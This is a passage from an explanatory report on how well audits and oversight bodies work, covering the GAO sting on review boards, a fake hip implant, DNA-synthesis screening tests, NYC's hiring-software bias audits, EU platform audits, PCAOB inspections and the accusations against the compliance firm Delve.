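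One board voted 7–0 to approve the study and called the device "probably very safe" in its minutes. It asked for small changes, such as a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, but never asked to see the animal tests mentioned in the plan. It also accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, though a quick search of the FDA's public database would have cast doubt on that claim.

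The other two boards sent back so many questions that the investigators withdrew the plan. An employee of one board later called it "junk". A member of the other said it was the riskiest thing he had seen there, and that his colleagues had voted unanimously to reject it.

ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast conceded in a statement that it had been mistaken to rely on its members' professional credentials to protect the system. The FDA pressed it to stop taking on new studies. In April 2009 Coast announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its work, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Until then it had been a respectable firm that had approved trials for major drug companies.

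The GAO deceived Coast and the two other boards, and none of them questioned the forged licence. Those two objected because they read the plan and found too little evidence that the device was safe. The contrast with Coast is therefore good evidence that the boards differed in diligence. However, Kutz mentions the false claim of FDA clearance only in connection with Coast, which took it as a reason to skip the risk assessment. If the other boards never received that claim, Coast faced a somewhat harder test.

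The GAO also set up a fake review board and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. The federal health department registered the fake board and then approved an "assurance" from the fake device company, which had named the board as its overseer. An assurance is a promise to follow the rules on human research, and a company must make one before it can receive federal research money.

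Officials told the GAO that three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month and did not check whether the information was true. They expected fraud to be discovered later, when a company applied for funding. But one of the boards that rejected the study said the assurance number on the company's website had made it seem more credible. This supports the industry groups' worry about California's register of AI auditors, since even a careful professional took a number from an unchecked list as a good sign.

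### A hip implant that existed only on paper

Three years later, the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the notified bodies that approve medical devices in Europe. Their reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer. They invented a metal-on-metal hip implant called the Changi TMH, modelled on one that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress's *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The EU had 78 notified bodies at the time.

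The reporters wrote in the hip implant's technical file that it had released potentially toxic amounts of metal into the body in tests. The design still passed, according to Medindia's *Joint study finds EU agencies responsible for safety of medical devices*.

The investigation also recorded how notified bodies sought business. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports an allegation that some offered advice on presenting products made elsewhere as locally manufactured. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul with an organisation that offered to certify products for European patients.

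The reporters approached 14 notified bodies, mostly about price and procedure, and not all of them passed the Changi hip. For most of them, the only evidence is what their staff told a prospective client. These conversations help show the incentives that come with client-paid auditing, but they can't show how often notified bodies approve dangerous implants. Passing the design was also only part of certification, and the hip's manufacturer had no factory to inspect.

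Campaigners used the affair to argue for stricter law, but the reform had already begun. The European Public Health Alliance's *New scandal over Medical Devices* (2012) notes that the European Commission had published its proposal on 26 September, a month before the investigation appeared. The scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone had already put pressure on the Commission.

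The resulting Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021. Besides the stricter designation of notified bodies, it addresses several of the weaknesses that the reporters had exploited:

- A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier applications. This makes it harder to shop for a pass.
- For the highest-risk implants, the notified body generally has to submit its assessment of the clinical evidence to an independent panel of experts.
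- The notified body must visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years, and test samples of what it finds there.

The EU kept private notified bodies that charge the manufacturer. The fake hip tested these bodies, which the surprise visits to manufacturers don't do. National authorities may review a notified body without notice, but the Regulation doesn't require anyone to send it a fake application. A file like the Changi's would now have to pass more reviewers, so approval is less likely, but only another covert test could show by how much.

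### Test orders for DNA

In 2023, 36 of 38 companies filled a research team's test orders for DNA (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the suppliers' trade body, called the study misleading. It said that the orders were legitimate because they were affiliated with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the companies knew this, and that its members had correctly screened both the sequences and the customer.

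The trade body's reply has some force, because a supplier may ship a worrying sequence to a laboratory with a good reason to have it. The count therefore can't show how these companies would have treated a stranger, though the reply doesn't show that they would have turned one away. Epstein and colleagues also cite interviews with 18 companies, which found that the sensitivity of screening varied among suppliers.

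One way to settle the argument is to vary the customer and the sequence separately. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a partnership of researchers, companies and government, planned such a test for 2024 and 2025 with money from Sentinel Bio, which also helped fund the laboratory trial with novices. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a team that would place orders through suppliers' normal channels, varying the type of customer and the risk of the sequence. Any difference in how a supplier treats the same sequence when different customers order it would show what its customer check contributes.

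Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, compares this approach with two announced ones.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency test: the supplier screens a set of sequences from an assessor | Whether the supplier can recognise dangerous sequences | How it handles real orders and follows up on doubtful ones |
| Audit: an assessor examines procedures and past decisions | Every part of the process, including record keeping and cybersecurity | Whatever the records leave out or misstate |
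| Stress test: an assessor orders as a customer | How the supplier behaves in practice | Whatever a customer can't see |

Mackelprang recommended starting with proficiency tests, because assessors can only judge suppliers fairly against clear standards, and in mid-2025 such standards existed only for sequence screening. This order is sensible, partly because stress tests are harder to arrange. Testers need plausible names, addresses and means of payment, and they need to coordinate with the FBI because a diligent supplier may report the fictitious customer.

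Companies have also tested screening software openly. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, several DNA suppliers and other organisations reported that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening tools. They helped develop a patch, after which the software flagged all but 3% of the dangerous sequences, according to Epstein and colleagues. This kind of test does not show how carefully staff handle a flagged order, but it allowed the researchers to help fix a weakness that a covert tester working alone could only have reported.

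Publishing the results is harder for DNA suppliers than for review boards. Once the public knew Coast's name, its clients could go elsewhere, but naming a supplier that ships dangerous DNA would also show attackers where to order it. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. The goals are for 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic red-teaming, and for outsiders not to be able to work out easily which suppliers might let an order through. Keeping the names confidential is prudent, but careless suppliers then have no fear of losing customers, so a regulator who knows the names has to put pressure on them.

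### Making the tests compulsory

The US government has promised such tests before. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests for DNA screening. The department had produced none by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order.

The White House tried again on 5 November 2026 with a new DNA screening policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from certified suppliers. NIST, the federal standards institute, will verify the screening software and red-team both the software and the suppliers. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect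 in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's duties also depend on available funding. Wang (2026), in the newspaper China Science Daily, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

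Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. The department would have to set up audits of how suppliers check orders and customers, including adversarial tests "at random intervals". A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

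Random timing matters because a supplier that expects one test each spring could hire extra reviewers for that season. Random timing isn't enough by itself, since staff who recognise a test order will still treat it with special care. The bill lets the department decide whether the tests are covert and who carries them out.

The reporting requirement is weak because the department would have to tell Congress each year how many suppliers it had verified, but not how many had failed a test. Congress would need the failure rate to judge whether the system works, and the department could publish it without naming anyone. The bill's section on lawsuits also mistakenly cites a paragraph on grace periods that doesn't exist.

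The Senate referred S. 3741 to its commerce committee the day it was introduced. On 12 November NTI still described the bill as pending, along with a House counterpart, H.R. 10197. NTI urged the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the combined version early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce the combined version as a new bill.

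### Arriving unannounced at drug factories

Drug regulators rely on surprise inspections because an inspector can't see how a factory fills vials by posing as a customer. The FDA generally inspects American plants without warning. It used to give most foreign plants notice, sometimes 12 weeks, partly because inspectors needed visas and help with travel. In that time, managers can repair equipment and coach staff, and dishonest ones can rewrite batch records.

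In 2014 the FDA's office in India began a pilot of inspections with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reported that the share of inspections with the most serious outcome rose by almost 60%. The FDA ended the pilot in 2015, apparently without publishing a formal evaluation. The increase may mean that advance notice had helped plants hide problems. But the agency was also growing more suspicious of falsified data at Indian plants then, so its inspectors may have chosen worse plants or looked harder.

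The FDA later started another pilot in India and China, and a law passed in December 2022 required it to study the effect of announcing foreign inspections. In May 2025 the agency said it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, arguing that it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often at foreign plants as at American ones, even though the foreign plants had had time to prepare.

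That is a good reason to inspect foreign plants more closely and at least as strictly as American ones. But it doesn't measure the effect of surprise, because foreign and American plants may differ in many other ways. To measure that effect, the FDA could randomly choose which foreign plants get notice and send the same inspectors to both groups. If inspectors find serious problems at 10% of plants with notice and 20% of those without, about 200 inspections of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The FDA carries out about 3,000 foreign inspections a year across all the products it regulates, so an experiment of this size seems feasible.

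### From a few tests to a whole industry

Coast's vote alone proved that a dangerous study could get approval, but it can't show how common such approvals were. If the GAO had picked its three boards at random, one approval in three would be consistent with anything from about 1% to 91% of boards approving the study. The GAO instead picked boards that required less initial paperwork than others, which was a reasonable way to look for a weak point. Such boards may also be less careful, so the true rate among all boards was probably lower than one in three.

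In the DNA test, 36 of 38 orders were filled, and the corresponding range of 82% to 99% is narrow enough to be useful. But the dispute is about what the orders measured, and more orders of the same kind would not resolve it.

A regulator that wants a failure rate for a whole industry should draw organisations at random from a complete list, send each the same request, and decide beforehand what counts as a failure. If 10 of 30 randomly chosen review boards approved a bad study, the range for the failure rate among all boards would shrink to between 17% and 53%. The regulator would also have to repeat the test, because publicity may make organisations more careful for a while.

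Judging an individual organisation takes several test requests. A DNA supplier that misses half of all dangerous orders has a 50% chance of catching a single test order. If the regulator places five test orders over two years and the supplier's mistakes are independent, the supplier has about a 3% chance of catching all five.

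## The record of audits required by law

When a law requires many companies to have the same kind of audit every year, outsiders can compare the reports without placing any test orders. Since 2023, New York City has required audits of hiring software and the EU has required audits of the largest online platforms. The United States has required audits of public companies' accounts since the 1930s. The three regimes differ most in whether anyone reviews the auditors' work afterwards.

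### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool to have the tool audited for bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic groups, and each combination of the two. For a tool that picks candidates, this is the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. The city's rules give an example:

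| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. All three groups in the table have ratios above 0.8. In the city's full example, only the ratio for Native American women is below 0.8, at 0.79. The tool selected seven of the 17 applicants in that group. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

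Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, although it may violate other laws against discrimination.

Some tools score candidates instead of picking them. The auditor then counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of those are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview, a disparity the audit would not detect.

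The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the rules otherwise mostly let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Few employers posted an audit

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023 they had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers, including two reports that employers supplied when asked, and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

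The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use the same software and only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't see how it weighs a score. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have had an audit and not published it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

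They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops and warehouses.

Employers have a good reason to decide they are exempt. A missing audit costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation, while a published impact ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case. Employers with good results may therefore be overrepresented among the published audits. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found, only nine were below 0.8.

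### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. Some employers replaced the first year's audit with the second at the same web address, and the earlier results would have been lost if the researchers hadn't saved copies.

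The researchers found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits because one report may cover several tools or jobs. The reports came from 31 organisations, and 11 auditing firms wrote them. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each wrote 20% of the reports, and BABL AI wrote another 16%. The researchers could find audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. By an industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though much of it may fall outside the law.

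In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower rate that Wright and colleagues counted, nine low ratios in 386, because one audit can contain many ratios. An audit that reports every category contains 23. If each had a nine in 386 chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. Many of these ratios describe small groups, for which chance alone can produce a low figure. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall.

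Some of the arithmetic in the audits was wrong or at least puzzling. The group with the highest selection rate has a ratio of 1 by definition, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. In most such cases, the auditor had apparently excluded some groups when choosing the comparison group. In other reports, the selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selected candidates in the same table, an error that a careful check by the auditing firm would have caught.

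Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports used "test data", which the law allows when there isn't enough data from real applicants. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit of random scores will show little or no bias whatever the tool does, because none of the scores come from the tool.

The law also lets employers pool their data with other users of the same tool, which helps when each has few applicants. But a reader usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Several audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies, contained many identical results, which pooling may explain. Pooling also allows an employer with an unusually harsh cut-off score to post an audit based mostly on data from companies with more lenient ones.

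### The applicants who aren't counted

Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave those who don't out of the ratios. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several, the people left out far outnumbered those counted.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose that x applicants' race is unknown. At one extreme, all of them belong to a single group and the tool rejected every one. At the other, they all belong to that group and the tool selected them all. The group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

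selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The city's example mentions 250 people of unknown sex or race. If the race of all 250 was unknown, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170/640, or 27%, to 420/640, or 66%. With the rate for white applicants unchanged, the impact ratio, which the audit would report as 0.84, could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

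When the researchers applied this method to the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the extreme cases are unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the others, the share fell to 28%. These figures show that many reassuring ratios depend on people the auditor knew nothing about, but they are not estimates of how many tools discriminate.

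Auditors and vendors were often less cautious. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditing firm declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool, but companies choose what to publish, so the firm may have failed tools in unpublished audits.

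The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. In some of the other cases, the next audit may not have been due yet, or the employer may have stopped using the tool.

*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The published reports support that judgement, but they can't show how often the auditors' figures were wrong, because outsiders had no access to the applicants' records and nobody repeated the calculations.

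### When the state checked the city

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

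Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state auditors questioned the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, one of the two most common auditors under the law, so their firm has a stake in how the city enforces it.

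If all 17 cases are real and include the one the city found, the city's reviewers missed 94% of them. The reviewers didn't use their written procedure for such reviews or ask for the help available from the city's technology office. These figures don't give a failure rate for bias auditors, because the 17 are only potential violations, one company can account for several of them, and some were the employer's fault, such as hiding the summary on an obscure page. The 32 companies also came from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had published an audit, so employers that published nothing were excluded.

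The state auditors also made a small number of undercover calls to the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The city relied on complaints to find violators, but Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two in the period under review. Applicants rejected by software seldom know that it was used, let alone whether the law covered it.

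Six months earlier, Mayuga (2025) had told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. That is a fair excuse for weak reviews, but it gives little support to the department's reply to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department wouldn't have such evidence, because it waits for complaints and its helpline loses most of them.

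The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had found.

### A tougher agency in 2026

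A new mayor took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his first three months. The department sued a food delivery company over couriers' pay and won more than $2.2 million in penalties from an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. The law firm lists no case under Local Law 144.

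By November the department had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department with its own complaints portal, but the office could only recommend penalties.

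These changes address the shortage of staff and skill that Mayuga described. More staff would still have trouble deciding which employers need an audit, because that depends on how each employer weighs a score. The city could settle this by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to report it, whether or not the employer thinks the law applies.

### Audits of the largest online platforms

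The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers most of its duties under the Act, from handling complaints to reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children.

The independence rules are stricter than New York's. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to sell them for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report goes to the European Commission, and the platform must publish a version with confidential material removed. Null compliance isn't a problem here, because the Commission names the services that must comply and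 a platform can't decide for itself that it is exempt.

The first reports appeared in November 2024. The big four accounting firms did most of the audits, with EY auditing Google and Meta. FTI Consulting, an advisory firm, audited X. Holistic AI, one of the two busiest bias auditors in New York, audited Wikipedia.

For each duty, the auditor concludes that the platform complied, complied with room for improvement, or did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a faulty entry in an advertising archive can have the same effect as a failure to protect children. Negative opinions were common in the first round, but they are a poor guide to how badly a platform behaved, and the conclusions on individual duties are more informative.

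These negative findings are some evidence that auditors paid by the client sometimes report bad news. The auditors knew that the Commission would read their reports and could investigate compliance with the same duties itself. But a client can tolerate an auditor who finds many small faults and misses the expensive one, so the number of negative findings doesn't show whether the auditors were lenient.

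Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the Act passed, that the auditors would depend on a handful of very large clients. That dependence can influence audits more easily because some duties are vague. A platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and someone has to decide what that means for a video feed. In the first round, auditors relied partly on definitions and benchmarks that the platforms had written. An auditor can accept a low benchmark and still apply it honestly. The Illinois audits of frontier developers will have the same weakness.

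Nobody routinely repeats the auditors' work, but the Commission does investigate platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Comparing such decisions with the auditors' conclusions about the same duties and period would reveal some false passes. It wouldn't give the rate of false passes across all audits, because the Commission investigates where it already suspects a problem.

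### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through fees, so the auditors neither choose nor pay their inspectors.

The inspectors choose some of a firm's finished audits, read the working papers and question the staff. They list the audits in which the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 they found such deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the big four firms in the United States, the share fell from 26% to 20%.

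An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are right. For example, if an auditor accepts a company's valuation of its warehouses without testing it, the audit is deficient even if the valuation is correct. A deficiency rate of 39% is therefore compatible with the low rate of serious misstatements that Doxey and colleagues reported. The board measures how often the auditor issued an opinion without doing enough work, and only some of those opinions would be false passes, in the terms used for audits of AI or medical devices.

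The 39% also isn't the share of all audits that are deficient, because the inspectors mostly choose audits that seem likely to have gone wrong, based on the industry, the complexity of the company or the auditor's past record. They choose a smaller number at random. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 100 are risky, and that 40% of the risky ones and 10% of the others are deficient. Then 130 of the firm's audits, or 13%, are deficient. If the inspectors review 40 risky audits and ten others, they should expect to find about 17 deficient ones, or 34% of those they review.

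The published figure can also be too low. Inspectors usually read only the parts of an audit they consider most important, so they may miss a deficiency elsewhere in the file. Because they choose a different mix of companies and topics each year, the fall from 46% to 39% may partly reflect an easier mix. The board warns that its results don't represent all of a firm's audits.

Choosing risky files is still sensible for finding and correcting bad audits, since 50 random files from the imaginary firm would include only six or seven bad ones, but it can't also provide an unbiased deficiency rate. The board could publish the results for its random files separately. If inspectors examined 200 random files in full and found 40 deficient, the rate for all audits would probably lie between 15% and 26%.

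Inspections can lose their value if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will open. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. Its staff had obtained the lists from people at the audit oversight board, then gone back and revised some of the working papers.

There is reasonable evidence that the inspections improve audits as well as measure them. For years some foreign governments barred the board from inspecting auditors in their countries, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The two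 groups had looked alike before inspections began. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

### What a second look makes possible

Of these three regimes, only the American one for company accounts produces a regular figure for its auditors' failures, and that figure needs the caveats about selection. In New York, the state's single review found weak supervision but did not check any auditor's figures against the applicants' records. The EU has detailed audit reports, but nobody routinely re-examines them. Publishing more detail wouldn't solve this, because a reader can spot an impossible ratio or a missing date in a report but can't spot plausible numbers that an auditor has invented.

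The back-checks in Gujarat came closer to measuring a true error rate than any of the three. A city could do the same for hiring software by requiring employers to keep the tool's inputs and outputs for a year. The city could then draw 30 audits at random and pay a second firm to recalculate the ratios from the original records. This would catch invented or mistaken figures, but not errors caused by missing race data or by a measure that ignores the employer's real cut-off. Illinois could do something similar for frontier developers. An official can tell from the redacted reports the state will receive that a section is missing, but not that a finding is wrong.

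## When certificates prove unreliable

PIP, a French company, sold breast implants filled with silicone not approved for medical use, while a well-known German certifier vouched for its quality system. French courts have established the facts of the fraud. The accusation against Delve, an American compliance software company, is that its clients' audit reports contained the auditor's conclusions before any audit took place. This accusation rests mainly on an anonymous investigation, and Delve denies it.

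### What a SOC 2 report is

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report gives an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects customer data, so that customers don't each have to inspect its systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards. The report normally covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as privacy. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period of months.

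Most American states allow only licensed firms of certified public accountants to perform SOC 2 examinations, according to Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*. A software company can collect the evidence, but it can't give the opinion unless it is also a licensed accounting firm.

A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as *The Risks of Quick-Turn SOC Engagements and What CPAs Should Know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) discusses. An auditor can issue a report that lists several failed tests. Buyers often overlook this. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing teams that demand the report, receive it and move on.

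Accountants were already worried about the market before the accusations against Delve became public. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, 1 February 2026) described dozens of software vendors that promised results within weeks or even hours and sent clients to networks of often small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said any five reports from such a source would be identical apart from the client's logo. He was talking about the market in general and named no company.

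### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, two students who met at MIT, founded Delve in 2023 as a compliance company whose selling point was speed. It had more than 500 customers, according to Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance*.

In late December 2025, an anonymous email told several hundred clients that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was open to the public. Kaushik told clients that human error had exposed the document and that their reports were still valid. Both sides agree that the spreadsheet existed and linked to drafts. In March 2026, DeepDelver published *Delve*, an analysis of the files that accused the company of fraud. Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of anonymous former customers.

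The central accusation is that Delve wrote the parts of the report that only an auditor may write.

| Part of a SOC 2 report | Who should write it | Who wrote it, according to DeepDelver |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Auditor | Delve's template |
| Statement that the description is accurate | Client | Template, signed by the client |
| Description of the company and its security | Client | Template, plus a few paragraphs and two diagrams from the client |
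| List of controls | Client, often with a vendor's help | Delve's template |
| Tests and their results | Auditor | Delve's template |

DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files, and 492 of them contained the same ungrammatical sentence about security policies. Some drafts included the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the client had supplied its description or signature. Someone had typed "sdf" as a company name in the spreadsheet, and the same letters appeared in a finished draft, which suggests that software filled in the reports. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number under the opinion.

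The count of 494 overstates the number of clients, since it includes test documents and duplicates. The sample is still large, and outsiders can repeat the search because DeepDelver published the files.

Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates do explain much of the similarity, because many small software companies rent servers from the same few providers and need similar controls. An auditor may reasonably test these controls in the same way and describe the tests in the same words.

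Templates are a much weaker explanation for identical findings of fact. All 259 Type II reports stated that the client had no security incidents, no significant changes among its key people and no departing customers during the audit period. If each client independently had a 95% chance of having no significant change in key people, which is generous for young companies, the chance that all 259 had none would be about one in 590,000. Someone almost certainly wrote that sentence without checking whether it was true of each client.

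According to DeepDelver, Delve also told a client that the drafts were only a starting point. The drafts would be harmless if auditors later tested the controls and corrected the text. But DeepDelver says the final reports have the same text as the drafts, and gives two companies' reports as examples. In one of them, the only change was the auditor's digital signature. This is strong evidence about those two companies. Delve is well placed to settle whether the final reports match the drafts by publishing a comparison of every draft with its final version.

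Other accusations rely more on the word of unnamed people. DeepDelver's account of one client's experience describes ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, ten standard risks for every company, and a public web page that listed security measures before the client had done any work. Screenshots support parts of this. Outsiders can check the web pages more easily, and Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* notes the claim that 321 of 322 listed identical controls. DeepDelver also names managers who it says knew of the fraud, but some of the evidence is very thin, such as a first name typed into a test entry.

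That account also reflects badly on the client, which adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave prospective customers false answers about the client's security.

### What investors, clients and accountants did

The founders rejected the accusations in a video on 3 April. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they blamed a "coordinated smear campaign" and said the posts mixed invented claims with selected screenshots. By then the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, which Kocalar described as parting ways. Inc. reports that several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to competitors.

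In the written statement *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience, said Delve had grown fast and fallen short of its own standard, and announced that it was dropping audit firms that didn't meet its standards. This implies that some of its auditors were not good enough, but it isn't an admission that the reports were false.

The AICPA is investigating, and its notice in *System and Organization Controls* doesn't name the vendor, but the description fits Delve. The institute can discipline its own members and refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountants, but it has no such power over a software company. None of these steps by investors, clients or accountants is a finding that Delve or its auditors committed fraud.

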